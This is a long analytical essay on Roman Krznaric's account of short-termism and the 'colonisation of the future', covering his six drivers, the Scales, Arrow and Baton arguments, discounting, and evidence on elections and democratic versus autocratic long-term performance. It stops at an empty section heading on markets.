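# Roman Krznaric on the "tyranny of the now" and the colonisation of the future

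## Krznaric's account of why societies think short-term

Short-termism is the habit people, governments and companies have of giving near-term results too much weight relative to later ones. Roman Krznaric, an Australian-born social philosopher, calls its hold on politics, business and daily life "the tyranny of the now". In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), his best-known book, he argues that six forces, some centuries old, push modern societies towards short time horizons. He also argues that living people treat the future as empty land, where they can leave waste, debt and risk because nobody seems to be there to object.

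Krznaric grew up in Sydney and Hong Kong and took a doctorate in political science at the University of Essex, according to the biography beside his talk *Becoming a Better Ancestor* (2020). He spent a decade researching and teaching democratic governance, then left academic life, founded an arts organisation called the Empathy Museum, and wrote about empathy for people living on the margins today. He told Caspar Henderson, in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, that he had always struggled with how to empathise with people not yet born, "whose lives you can barely imagine". In March 2019, while working on his new book, he was still asking readers of his blog post *Have We Colonised The Future?* to send him answers.

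The book's title comes from Jonas Salk, who led the team behind the first successful polio vaccine. Salk asked in 1977, "Are we being good ancestors?", as Morris recounts in *Roman Krznaric talks to Huw Morris about his latest book*. Krznaric also draws on the musician Brian Eno, who coined the phrase "the long now" in 1979. Eno complained that people's sense of "now" kept shrinking, and thought they would need a longer one to care about later generations. Krznaric told Henderson that he kept Eno's essay on his desk for the three years he spent on the book.

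### How long is long-term?

While researching *The Good Ancestor*, Krznaric spoke to dozens of psychologists, economists, officials and investors. He wrote in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking, that all of them wanted more of it but few could explain what it was. Krznaric defines it as thinking at least a hundred years ahead. That is about the length of a long human life, so anyone who looks that far has to picture a world they can influence but will not live in. Companies that talk of the long term seldom mean more than a decade. For most people, according to a line Derek Sivers copied into his reading notes on the book, the future "goes dark after 15 to 20 years".

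A century is a demanding standard, and some schemes Krznaric admires fall well short of it. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales examines the effects of policy thirty years ahead. Future Design, a Japanese movement he often praises, asks residents planning their town to imagine themselves living in 2060. Krznaric has since relaxed the standard himself, saying in Earth4All's undated interview *Decolonising future generations through long-term thinking* that in practice nobody needs to project 100 or 300 years ahead, provided that people live within the planet's limits. The century figure is more useful for prompting people to think past their own deaths than for testing whether a policy is long-term.

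### The six drivers

Krznaric sums up his explanation in a diagram, "The Tug of War for Time". It shows six "drivers of short-termism": digital distraction, the tyranny of the clock, speculative capitalism, political presentism, networked uncertainty and perpetual progress. It sets these against six ways of thinking long-term, including "cathedral thinking", which means starting projects that their planners will not live to see finished.

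Krznaric uses the term "political presentism" for politics focused only on the next election or poll. Part of his argument is the familiar point that a politician who funds a benefit thirty years away has to defend the cost in the next campaign, while a successor gets the credit. He adds that companies and other organised groups capture governments and use them to serve their own near-term interests. In The Irish Times' *Your 'marshmallow brain' vs your 'acorn brain'*, he specifically mentions corporate political funders, as well as the pressure of round-the-clock media.

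The most distinctive part of Krznaric's argument concerns people who cannot vote because they do not exist yet. In *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?* (2020) he calls their absence a "temporal design flaw" in democracy, one that persists under every electoral system and every division of powers. Politicians gain little by serving people who will never vote for them. In *Four Ways to Redesign Democracy for Future Generations* (2020) he points out that the unborn also cannot march or block a bridge, as the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement did. He told Henderson that Donella Meadows's book *Thinking in Systems* helped him see this as a failure of feedback: a body that overheats starts to sweat, but a government that harms people in 2100 gets no signal back from them.

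Longer terms of office would ease the electoral pressure and tighter rules on political money would weaken capture by special interests, but neither would give the unborn political representation. Krznaric therefore thinks it wishful to rely on electing far-sighted politicians and wants new institutions instead. He rejects the inference that autocracies must plan better, citing the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, Jamie McQuilkin's ranking of countries by how well their long-term policy serves later generations, on which democracies tend to score higher. This evidence is in slight tension with his diagnosis, because if governments that face no real elections mostly do worse by later generations, the electoral cycle can explain only part of the problem.

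Krznaric uses "speculative capitalism" to describe markets that reward quick gains and go through booms and busts. His examples run from the Dutch tulip bubble of 1637 to the financial crash of 2008, and he expects another crash, "waiting around the corner". In a boom, buyers profit by selling before the price falls, so an asset's value in twenty years hardly matters to them. He writes that businesses can barely see past the next quarterly report. He told The Irish Times that a firm whose shareholders want early gains will struggle to take the long view, however fine its mission statement, and suggested that companies stop tying managers' pay to short-term targets such as profit and market share.

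Krznaric discusses speculation and quarterly pressure close together, but they are different things. The Dutch who bid up tulip bulbs had no quarterly reports, and a manager can cut research spending to meet a forecast even in a calm market. In both cases, the reward comes before the consequences. A longer horizon alone would not satisfy Krznaric. He likes to quote Gus Levy, a former head of the bank Goldman Sachs, who boasted that his firm was "long-term greedy". Krznaric grants that this is long-term thinking of a kind, but he objects to its goal of profit.

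Krznaric sees digital distraction as one driver of short-term thinking. He describes an addiction to clicks, swipes and scrolls, which social media companies feed with small, frequent rewards. Constant news keeps attention on whatever happened in the last hour. His favourite symbol of this is the "Buy Now" button, which removes the pause between wanting a thing and paying for it. To restore that pause, he half-seriously proposes a "buy later" menu that would let shoppers choose to buy in a week, a month or a year, or to borrow from a friend. Anyone who chose a year would get an email twelve months later asking whether they still wanted the item.

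Even so, he thinks phones are too shallow an explanation. In *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, he told Luke Robert Mason that neither phones nor human nature alone can account for short-termism, because it has "a deep history". The tulip bubble came more than three centuries before the smartphone, and what he calls the tyranny of the clock began earlier still. The first mechanical clocks, in the fourteenth century, chimed perhaps once an hour or once a quarter. By 1700 most clocks had minute hands, and by 1800 second hands were standard. Merchants needed to measure time, and later so did factory owners, who could pace their workers by it. Trading algorithms that deal in nanoseconds continue this trend. Over the centuries, he argues, people in the West lost touch with the slow cycles of nature and came to care more about the fiscal year than the solar year.

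The dates don't show that people began planning over shorter spans as they measured time more finely, and one of Krznaric's own favourite examples suggests otherwise. Victorian London began building sewers that the city still uses after the "Great Stink" of 1858, when second hands had been standard for half a century. Clocks may well have made working days more hurried without shortening anyone's view of the future. Krznaric's argument requires that hurry lead to short-term thinking, which he mostly assumes.

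He treats the remaining two drivers more briefly. One is networked uncertainty, by which he means that events and risks in different countries now depend on one another, so trouble spreads fast and even the near future becomes hard to predict. Planning far ahead then seems pointless. He says this amplifies short-termism, but gives no dated example of it in the Long Now essay.

Perpetual progress is the belief that material growth, especially GDP growth, can continue without end. Krznaric compares believers to a child who keeps blowing up a balloon and never expects it to burst. He argues that growth is driving carbon emissions and species loss past safe limits. He also acknowledges the benefits of progress, and told Mason that his own partner would probably have died giving birth to their twins before modern medicine and public health. Perpetual progress is still an odd member of the list,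 because people who believe in it think about the future a good deal and expect it to be better. The belief counts as short-termism only because it leaves out the later costs of growth.

The drivers also reinforce one another. Business money brings the market's short horizons into politics, and constant news gives politicians a new crisis to answer before they have dealt with the last one. Faster clocks made faster trading possible. Governments and companies pursue the same growth figures, which is why Krznaric describes the obsession with progress as "looming behind it all". He calls the combination a "toxic cocktail" and, following the geographer Jared Diamond, links short-term decisions to the collapse of past civilisations. He does not rank the six drivers or estimate how much each contributes, so his account offers little guidance to a reformer who can tackle only one of them.

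### The marshmallow brain and the acorn brain

Krznaric attributes short-term thinking partly to biology. He uses the term "marshmallow brain" for the part of human neuroanatomy that seeks instant reward, which he says is about 80 million years old and shared with rats. The name comes from a 1960s experiment in which researchers gave children a marshmallow and promised a second to any child who could leave the first uneaten for fifteen minutes. He reports that most could not. The "acorn brain" is his term for the part that plans and strategises. He places it in the frontal lobe, especially the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and dates it to only two million years ago. He often says that a chimpanzee will strip a branch to make a tool for reaching termites but will never make a dozen and set them aside for next week.

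In his essay *How Humans Grew Acorn Brains*, also for the Long Now Foundation, he collects four explanations of where this ability came from. Hunters and foragers had to choose a route and estimate how long the journey would take. Grandmothers who helped keep children alive drew people into families that spanned about five generations. Cooperation depended on expecting favours to be returned later. Makers of complex stone tools had to plan a sequence of steps before striking the first flake.

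Krznaric thinks people can change short-termism because they are able to plan as well as grab at rewards. If they could only grab at rewards, institutions could at most restrain them. As it is, institutions can strengthen either tendency, and he argues that present ones strengthen the wrong one. He told Mason that the marshmallow brain is the more dominant of the two, so the capacity to plan needs strengthening. He also thinks that the story people tell about themselves affects how they behave, and cites studies in which economics students who were taught that humans are rational and self-interested then acted more selfishly.

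Krznaric acknowledges a well-known criticism of the marshmallow experiment, that children from poorer homes find it harder to wait, partly because they have less reason to trust that the second sweet will come. This criticism supports his argument more than he acknowledges, because it suggests that taking the reward now can be a sensible response to unreliable surroundings, which is close to what he says about politics and markets. The acorn brain is weaker evidence. The Great Wall of China and the medieval cathedrals show that people can organise work across generations, but not whether voters will do the same for strangers, and Krznaric himself warns that dictators have also planned for the very long term.

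### Earlier versions, and what has changed since 2020

Others made similar complaints before Krznaric. The Canadian scholar Harold Innis attacked the "present-mindedness" of the modern era in a 1950 lecture, according to The Conversation's *A new politics of time*. In 1978 the sociologist Elise Boulding diagnosed "temporal exhaustion", in which people out of breath from coping with the present have "no energy left for imagining the future" (quoted in an essay on the website of MAHB, an environmental network at Stanford). The French historian François Hartog wrote of "the tyranny of the instant" in *Regimes of Historicity*, published in French in 2003. His phrase is close to Krznaric's, but Hartog was describing how a whole culture experiences time, with the present crowding out both past and future. Krznaric focuses more on decisions and who bears their consequences, and his "political presentism"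 is a narrower idea than Hartog's "presentism". Krznaric's contribution is to combine such complaints into one list of causes and propose remedies.

His diagnosis has barely changed since. *History for Tomorrow* (2024) shifts the focus from the future to the past thousand years and looks for cases in which societies overcame a crisis. In *Mirar al pasado puede ayudar a orientarnos en este presente turbulento* (Palomeque, 2026), he said the book came from his frustration with politicians who thought only of the next election and hoped that technology would solve everything else. He compared learning from history to a driver checking the mirror as well as looking ahead. He added that powerful people have always abused history, and gave Donald Trump's nostalgia for the 1950s as a current example, which suggests that politicians can invoke the past and still think only of the next election.

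Krznaric makes the same argument in his talks. According to DLD's *Roman Krznaric* page, he spoke of "the tyranny of the now" at the organisation's Munich conference in 2025 and argued there a year later that history is a greater untapped resource than technology. In *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?* (2025), he recalled handing his ballot paper in a British election to his children because the result would matter to them for longer than to him.

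## The argument that the present treats the future as empty land

Krznaric's second claim draws on the history of Australia, where he grew up. When the British colonised the continent, they relied on a doctrine that lawyers now call terra nullius, Latin for "nobody's land", and took it as if its Indigenous inhabitants were not there. In *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?*, Krznaric (2020) argues that people today, particularly in rich countries, treat the future as tempus nullius, "nobody's time", taking what they like from it and dumping in it whatever they don't want to deal with.

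People will live in that future, but they cannot defend it. They have no vote and no money to spend in today's markets, so politicians and companies lose little by ignoring them. The living can therefore pass the burdens of present comforts on to them without their consent. Krznaric compares their exclusion to the past exclusion of slaves and women, and told Henderson that it calls for an "intergenerational liberation struggle" to win them rights and a voice.

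Future demand does affect market prices a little, because someone who owns a forest or an oilfield can make money by holding it for later buyers. The effect extends only as far ahead as owners care to look. Nobody owns the atmosphere in that way. Prices reflect the interests of future people least where the living are dumping something on them, as in most of Krznaric's examples.

He sometimes extends the comparison to people who are already alive. In *Think long term, act short term*, he told Manouvrier that Brexit was "active colonization" of the young by the old. Most voters over 65 had backed leaving the European Union, and most under 30 had opposed it. Four years later, many of the older voters had died, and people too young to vote in 2016 had come of age. But young adults took part in the vote they lost, and everyone knew that sixteen-year-olds existed, even though they were too young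 to vote. Brexit is an example of one generation outvoting another, a more ordinary complaint than tempus nullius.

### Where the metaphor came from

When Henderson brought up *The Future Eaters* (1994), Tim Flannery's ecological history of Australasia, Krznaric credited Flannery with the metaphor of colonising the future by consuming the natural wealth of later generations. However, Flannery's history does not fit well with terra nullius. He argued that the first people to reach Australia and New Zealand were future eaters too, and hunted large animals to extinction long before Europeans arrived. His future eaters are newcomers who use up an unfamiliar land faster than it can recover, whereas Krznaric's colonisers are powerful people who ignore the claims of others.

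The sociologist Anthony Giddens used the phrase "colonisation of the future" before Krznaric, in *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991), to describe how modern people and institutions claim territory in the future by forecasting, insuring and planning. This differs from Krznaric's meaning. A pension scheme colonises the future in Giddens's sense, and Krznaric would presumably support a good one. Ziauddin Sardar used the phrase in a third sense in *Colonizing the Future* (1993), where he accused Western forecasters of imposing their own picture of the future on everyone else.

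Barbara Adam and Chris Groves came closer to Krznaric in *Future Matters* (2007). They argued that modern economies treat the future as an empty, abstract space open to exploitation, which obscures the fact that it will be somebody else's present. This is most of Krznaric's idea of *tempus nullius*, though they don't use the phrase. Krznaric names no source for it, and several writers could easily have come up with it independently as a play on *terra nullius*. He adds a political argument by tying the idea to a doctrine used to dispossess people, which turns a criticism of how societies think about time into a demand for representation.

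### What the living leave behind

In March 2019 Krznaric listed four things that people dump on the future: "ecological degradation, technological risk, nuclear waste and public debt". By July 2020 he had dropped debt from the list, and he also left it out of his conversations with Henderson and Mason. He kept the rest of the charge, and in a 2025 talk he was still describing the future as a dumping ground for problems that people can't or won't solve.

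Ecological damage fits the comparison best. People who burn fossil fuels get the energy at once, while the carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after they die. Krznaric told Mason that humanity uses about 1.6 Earths' worth of resources a year, "depending on how you measure it", and produces more waste than forests, oceans and other natural sinks can absorb. Later generations can't undo some of the results, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet.

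Nuclear waste is a more complicated case because governments have considered the people who will live near it in the future. The waste can stay dangerous for thousands of years, as Krznaric says, and American rules for Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site once chosen for the country's waste, limit the radiation dose to people living nearby for up to a million years. Few other policies cover such a long period. Still, the United States never opened the site, and spent fuel has piled up at power stations. Politicians left the waste to future people even though planners had taken those people seriously, which supports Krznaric's complaint about politics more than his claim about how people picture the future.

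Technological risk, the broadest item on the list, includes engineered pandemics and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate). Krznaric told Mason that nobody can test a planetary experiment on another planet first, and that an experiment that stopped the Asian monsoon could kill billions. He thinks the living have no right to impose such a gamble on later generations.

In the 2020 essay, Krznaric names "AI-controlled lethal autonomous weapons" among the threats to future generations, alongside rising seas and the next pandemic, but does not explain why they would endanger later people more than the living. His 2024 book has a chapter on AI. According to *'History for Tomorrow' by Roman Krznaric* (2025), a review on an Australian blog, he compares AI with financial capitalism, using the Dutch East India Company and the Scottish financier John Law as examples. He sees both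 as human creations without feelings that grow into vast systems, where trouble in one part spreads to the rest. He worries about fake information, mass unemployment and military use. He looks for remedies in co-operatives and mutual aid societies, which spread ownership widely, and admits that changing who owns the AI industry would be hard.

Krznaric does not expect AI to solve the other problems either. When he announced *History for Tomorrow* in 2024, he complained of "tech gurus" who promise that carbon capture, synthetic biology and AI algorithms will rescue civilisation. In *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?*, the historian Peter McPhee admired the book's range but found many of its examples "highly selective". The comparison with finance is useful for thinking about ownership and contagion, but it adds little to the argument about tempus nullius, because most of the harms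 on Krznaric's list would fall first on people who can already vote.

Public debt fits the argument worst, and Krznaric had good reason to drop it. Suppose a government borrows £100 million from its own citizens. Forty years later taxpayers are still paying interest, but the bondholders who receive it are alive at the same time. As Abba Lerner argued in *The Burden of the National Debt* (1948), the payment moves money from some members of a later generation to others. That may be unfair to the taxpayers, but it does not make their generation poorer as a whole.

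Government debt does burden later generations in some circumstances. If foreigners hold the bonds, the interest leaves the country. If savers buy bonds when they would otherwise have financed factories or houses, later generations inherit fewer of both, as Franco Modigliani argued in *Long-Run Implications of Alternative Fiscal Policies and the Burden of the National Debt* (1961). The burden also depends on how the government uses the money. Later taxpayers benefit from a flood barrier that lasts a century, but not from a tax cut that their grandparents spent on holidays. Carbon dioxide differs from debt because the losses it causes in 2100 will not be paid to anyone.

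### The Scales, the Arrow and the Baton

Leaving something to later generations is not wrong merely because they did not consent to it. Today's Londoners, for example, did not consent to the Victorian sewers they inherited. Krznaric also needs to show why harm to people who do not yet exist should count, and he offers three arguments. He hopes they will help the cause of future generations as the arguments of eighteenth-century abolitionists helped the campaign against slavery.

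Krznaric calls the first argument the Scales and traces it to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He imagines a pair of scales with everyone alive in 2020, about 7.8 billion people, on one side and everyone who will be born in the next 50,000 years, whom he estimates at 6.75 trillion, on the other. The unborn outnumber the living by more than 860 to one, and he asks how anyone could ignore their wellbeing.

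Krznaric expects 135 billion births in the next thousand years, or 135 million a year, and 50,000 years at that rate makes 6.75 trillion. He says this assumes no mass extinction and no dramatic fall in births. A guest piece for the United Nations Development Programme leaves out these assumptions and rounds the number up to 7 trillion people "who will be born".

The number of people yet to be born depends heavily on whether annual births stay constant. With lifespans of about eighty years, 135 million births a year would keep the world's population near 11 billion for 50,000 years. If births fell by 1% each century, total future births over that period would be about 1.3 trillion. If women everywhere averaged 1.6 children from now on, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before, and only some 17 billion more people would ever be born. They would still outnumber the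 living by about two to one. The United Nations expects fewer births a year in 2100 than today.

Counting people also doesn't show how much a particular decision affects them. A new coal plant will affect people in 2100 and probably people in 3000, but few choices made now have foreseeable effects on someone born 40,000 years from now. The Scales give a reason to care about the future in general, but very little help in deciding what to do for it.

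Krznaric's Arrow argument, which does not depend on large numbers of people, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a person there. If the archer should have known that somebody might be in the wood, he is guilty of gross negligence, even though he could not have identified the victim. Parfit held that distance in time is no better an excuse than distance in space. Krznaric adds that planting a bomb on a train is just as wrong if it will kill a child in ten years as it would be if it went off now.

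This is the most persuasive of the three, because it only extends to later victims a rule people already accept. Parfit himself saw a difficulty, the non-identity problem. If a policy changes who is born, it seems to harm none of the people who are born. Krznaric's conclusion that "the fewer arrows we fire, the better" is also hard to apply in practice, because governments often have to choose between harms. A country that closes its nuclear power stations and burns more gas leaves less radioactive waste but more carbon dioxide, and the Arrow does not settle which is worse.

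The Baton applies the Golden Rule across generations: we should treat future generations as we would have wanted past generations to treat us. Krznaric thinks most people wish their ancestors had not left them colonial racism, patriarchal attitudes or an economy that runs on fossil fuels, and so have no grounds for passing on similar legacies. The rule covers gifts as well as harms. Krznaric retells a story from the Talmud about a man who plants a carob tree because his ancestors planted trees for him, even though it won't bear fruit in his lifetime.

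The Baton is harder to apply than it looks because people inherit good and bad legacies together. The industrial economy that warmed the climate also paid for hospitals and clean water, and many people would accept the whole inheritance if they could not choose only the good parts. The Baton can still rule out needless harm, where a generation could have had most of the benefit while harming its successors much less.

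### Discounting

When governments compare projects whose effects arrive at different times, they discount the future, giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it falls. Krznaric described discounting to Mason as "a bit like compound interest in reverse", and in his 2020 essay he calls it "almost a pure expression of the colonisation of the future". He says that discounting makes benefits more than about fifty years away negligible, so governments rarely back projects with long horizons.

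The effect can be large. To find what a future harm counts for today, an economist divides it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. At 3.5%, £1 million of harm in 100 years counts as about £32,000 today. At 1%, it counts as about £370,000, more than eleven times as much, so the reasons for choosing one rate over the other matter a great deal.

Economists often derive the rate from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

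r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly discount on people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With growth of 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so an extra pound then would count for half as much as one now, even if δ were zero and future wellbeing counted in full.

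Krznaric quotes Ramsey's 1928 judgement that discounting the welfare of later generations is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Ramsey made the remark in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, where he was objecting to pure time preference (δ), which counts later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. He did not object to the idea behind the growth term (ηg), that a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Krznaric's direct style hides this important distinction. The charge of colonisation fits pure time preference well, because it does treat later people as if they mattered less. The growth term, however, assumes that the future has inhabitants and that they will be better off.

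British practice shows how much each part matters. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, the Treasury builds its 3.5% rate from growth of 2%, an η of 1, and another 1.5% for time. Only 0.5% of that is pure time preference. The other 1% allows for the risk that some catastrophe will wipe out a project's benefits. The Treasury also lowers the rate for distant effects:

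| Years from now | Standard rate | Rate without pure time preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.57% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.14% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% | 1.71% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% | 1.29% |
| 301 or more | 1.0% | 0.86% |

On the standard schedule, a benefit fifty years away keeps about a fifth of its value, and the £1 million of harm in 100 years counts as about £51,000. The lower rates, which officials can use as a check on projects that shift wealth between generations, raise that figure to about £77,000. Removing the part that Ramsey condemned therefore increases the weight of the harm by half, but most of the reduction remains. Anyone who thinks £77,000 is still far too little has to dispute the allowance for catastrophe or the forecast of growth. The allowance for catastrophe is open to challenge because a 1% yearly risk, compounded over a century, implies a 63%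 chance that the benefits will be lost.

Krznaric does dispute the argument from growth. He told Mason that he couldn't see how "any amount of money in your pocket" would reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. This is a good objection to assuming that extra income can make up for every loss, and some economists share it. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson argued in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008) that as other goods become more plentiful, scarce natural ones become more valuable, and that this can offset much of the discounting. If ecological damage went far enough to make people poorer, g would turn negative. With δ at zero, η at 1 and consumption shrinking by 0.5% a year, the same £1 million of harm would count as about £1.65 million today. The Ramsey rule can therefore support Krznaric's conclusion if his fears about the future are right.

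He would still rather replace the calculation than correct it. Other species survive, he argues, by preserving the habitat their offspring will depend on, and people should likewise live within the planet's ecological limits. Such limits could rule out some projects. But a government choosing between a hospital and a tidal power scheme, both within the limits, would still have to decide how to weigh benefits in 2040 against benefits in 2090.

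## Evidence on elections, markets and phones as causes of short-termism

Krznaric supports his list of drivers mostly with history and anecdote. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied three of them more closely: elections, financial markets and digital media. To show that any of these causes short-termism, a researcher has to compare people or institutions exposed to it with similar ones that are not. Few studies do this, and most measure horizons of months or years, much shorter than the century Krznaric has in mind.

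### Elections

The economist William Nordhaus gave the electoral argument its standard form in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). A government can bring unemployment down within months by spending more, but the resulting inflation takes longer to arrive. If voters judge the government on the recent past, it does best to stimulate the economy just before an election and squeeze it soon afterwards, when voters still have years to forget. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in unemployment figures for nine countries from 1947 to 1972. He found it clearly in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, faintly in France and Sweden, and not at all in Australia, Britain, Canada or Japan.

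Later researchers turned to budgets, which politicians control more directly. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen examined 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001 in *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies* (2005). Deficits grew in election years, but countries holding their first few elections accounted for the whole effect. Andrew Philips found small but detectable election effects in a 2016 meta-analysis. Pierre Mandon and Antoine Cazals (2019) combined more than a thousand estimates from 46 studies and concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets before elections, but that researchers have exaggerated how much.

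These studies test whether politicians shift money by a few months, not whether they neglect the year 2100. Lotteries in Argentina come closer to testing the effect of a politician's time horizon. When democracy returned in 1983, members of the lower house were randomly assigned terms of two or four years, and in 2001 senators were randomly assigned terms of two, four or six years. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011) that legislators with longer terms worked harder, on measures such as attendance and the number of bills they introduced. They concluded that politicians put in more effort when they expect to be in office long enough to benefit from it. This supports Krznaric's reasoning about incentives, although legislators who work harder do not necessarily give more weight to the distant future.

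Voters may contribute to short-termism. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief, but not where it had paid for preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, so voters were rewarding the worse use of public money. Politicians seem to understand these incentives. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, the political philosopher Simon Caney recalls that David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, saw no reason to spend political capital in 1981 on "some other guy's problem in 2010".

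Voters may fail to reward prevention for reasons other than impatience. They may not notice a disaster that never happened, or may doubt that the money achieved anything. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate these explanations in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), a survey experiment in which they asked Americans about reforms to Social Security, the public pension, and varied when the benefits would arrive. Support fell when people had to wait longer, but impatience explained little of the fall. Much of it came from doubts that the policy would work so far ahead, or that later politicians would keep the promise.

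The distinction between impatient and doubtful voters matters for Krznaric's remedies. Impatient voters need persuading to care about later decades. Doubtful voters are like the child who eats the first marshmallow because the second may never come, and they need a reason to believe that the government will still be running the scheme in thirty years.

### Do democracies plan better than autocracies?

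Krznaric relies on McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index to compare whole political systems. According to *About the Index* on Roman Krznaric's website, McQuilkin estimates what people now invest or give up for later generations from nine indicators in three groups:

- environmental: change in forest cover, economic output relative to carbon footprint, and the share of energy from renewable and nuclear sources;
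- economic: wealth inequality, the balance of payments with other countries, and national savings after allowing for pollution and used-up resources;
- social: pupils per primary teacher, child mortality compared with what the country's income would predict, and how close the birth rate is to 1.8 children per woman.

McQuilkin averages the indicators within each group and combines the groups by multiplication, so a country cannot fully make up for a ruined environment with good schools. A tenth indicator lowers the score of countries that produce a lot of fossil fuel, by more than a third in the worst case. Such choices affect the ranking a good deal. Norway came first by some distance in the index published in 2018, but 26th in the revised version that Krznaric used, which includes the fossil-fuel penalty. Nuclear power improves a country's score, though Krznaric counts nuclear waste among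 the burdens on the future. McQuilkin left out government debt, which he did not consider a sign of short-termism.

In openDemocracy's *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, Krznaric reported what he and McQuilkin found when they compared the 2019 scores with a standard measure of liberal democracy:

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 60 | 62 |
| Average score out of 100 | 60 | 42 |
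| Countries among the top 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Countries among the bottom 25 | 4 | 21 |
| Share scoring above the midpoint | 75% | 37% |

The United Kingdom ranked 45th of 122 countries, behind China (25th) and Singapore (41st), the two states that admirers of far-sighted autocracy usually cite. The United States ranked 62nd. Krznaric contrasted the British rank with Boris Johnson's promise to "build back better" for future generations. The contrast is a fair debating point, but a rank only compares countries, and the indicators measure a country's results more than its government's intentions. For example, a country with mountains and heavy rain can score well on clean energy because it has good sites for dams.

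Wealth explains some of the gap, because rich countries are more often democratic and can afford more teachers. In the 2018 version of the index, national income per person accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, even though McQuilkin had already adjusted child mortality for income. But poorer countries such as Nepal did very well in the 2019 ranking. Krznaric and McQuilkin did not adjust their averages of 60 and 42 any further for wealth, so the averages don't show how much of the gap would remain between equally rich countries.

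Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, followed up the comparison with data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. They built a measure of "long-term benevolence" from six expert ratings, covering equal access to schooling and health care, spending on public goods, and how openly leaders justify and debate their policies. Democracies scored higher in every decade. The gap ranged from 0.74 to 1.57 standard deviations after adjusting for geography, religion, legal history and population density. The pattern also held without the high-income countries. On equal access to health care, for example, the remaining democracies averaged 1.07 and the autocracies −0.39, where scores in the whole sample ran from about −3 to 3.7.

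Half of those ratings concern public debate, which is close to what people mean by democracy. Millemaci and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the ratings for schooling, health and public goods, and most of their results held. Unlike the full measure, though, the narrower one didn't predict later public investment, which makes it less convincing as a measure of long-term commitment. They are also cautious about claiming causation, because the conditions that help a country become democratic may also help it plan. Wealth doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, although leaving out the richest countries is a cruder test than comparing countries with the same income.

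Krznaric reconciles these scores with his complaint about elections by arguing that democracies do better than autocracies but worse than they could. He argues that reformers can "design myopia out" of them with future generations commissioners, citizens' assemblies and more power for local government. The charity Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development concluded similarly in *The Intergenerational Solidarity Index* (2022) that short-termism isn't inherent in democracy, but that short-sighted forces constrain today's democracies.

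This is coherent, because democracies differ from autocracies in much more than their elections. They also have independent courts, a free press and opposition parties, which may help later generations more than the electoral cycle harms them. Autocrats have short horizons too. A ruler who fears a coup next month has less reason to plan than a president who faces the voters in four years, and Millemaci and colleagues cite research finding that economic growth slows as autocrats age. The index is therefore good evidence against replacing democracy with a benign dictatorship, but it can't show how much harm elections do. That would require comparing democracies with different electoral rules or terms of office.

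The institutions Krznaric recommends also depend on elected governments to survive. Caney notes that Israel's Commission for Future Generations lasted only from 2001 to 2006, and that Hungary created a commissioner in 2008 but abolished the post three years later under Viktor Orbán.

### White's rival explanation

Jonathan White, a political scientist at the London School of Economics who wrote *In the Long Run* (2024), blames short-termism on the decline of political organisations. Parties and movements used to give people a cause that would outlast them, he argues in LSE's *How ideas of the future can help us find time for democracy* (2024). A socialist who lost an election could treat it as a setback in a struggle that would take generations. Without such organisations people feel powerless, and every election looks like the last chance, because "things become emergencies when you feel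 powerless to address them".

White also links short horizons to work and debt. In an interview with LSE (2024), he said that workers in exhausting jobs concentrate on getting through the day, while those in insecure jobs find the future too unpredictable to bother with. Short contracts mean that their colleagues keep changing, and personal debt makes shared troubles look like private ones. He calls the result "the privatisation of the future". He thinks climate targets can make matters worse because a deadline focuses attention on the near future and on whatever officials can count.

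Both men want politics to look further ahead, but White does not think it is enough to encourage people to think about the long term. The members of Krznaric's citizens' assemblies are chosen by lot and then go home, so the assemblies would do little to rebuild the lasting organisations White has in mind. White's account also fits Jacobs and Matthews's experiment rather well. Voters who doubt that a thirty-year promise will be kept have more reason to believe it if it comes from a party that expects to last that long and has a reputation to protect.

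The decline in party membership is well documented. Ingrid van Biezen, Peter Mair and Thomas Poguntke found in *Going, Going, . . . Gone?* (2012) that fewer than one in twenty voters across 27 European democracies belonged to a party by the late 2000s. But White argues mainly from history, and falling membership doesn't show that weaker parties made anyone plan less far ahead. The mass parties of the 1950s and 1960s had long-term programmes and loyal members, yet they built economies that ran on coal and oil.

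### Markets and quarterly reports

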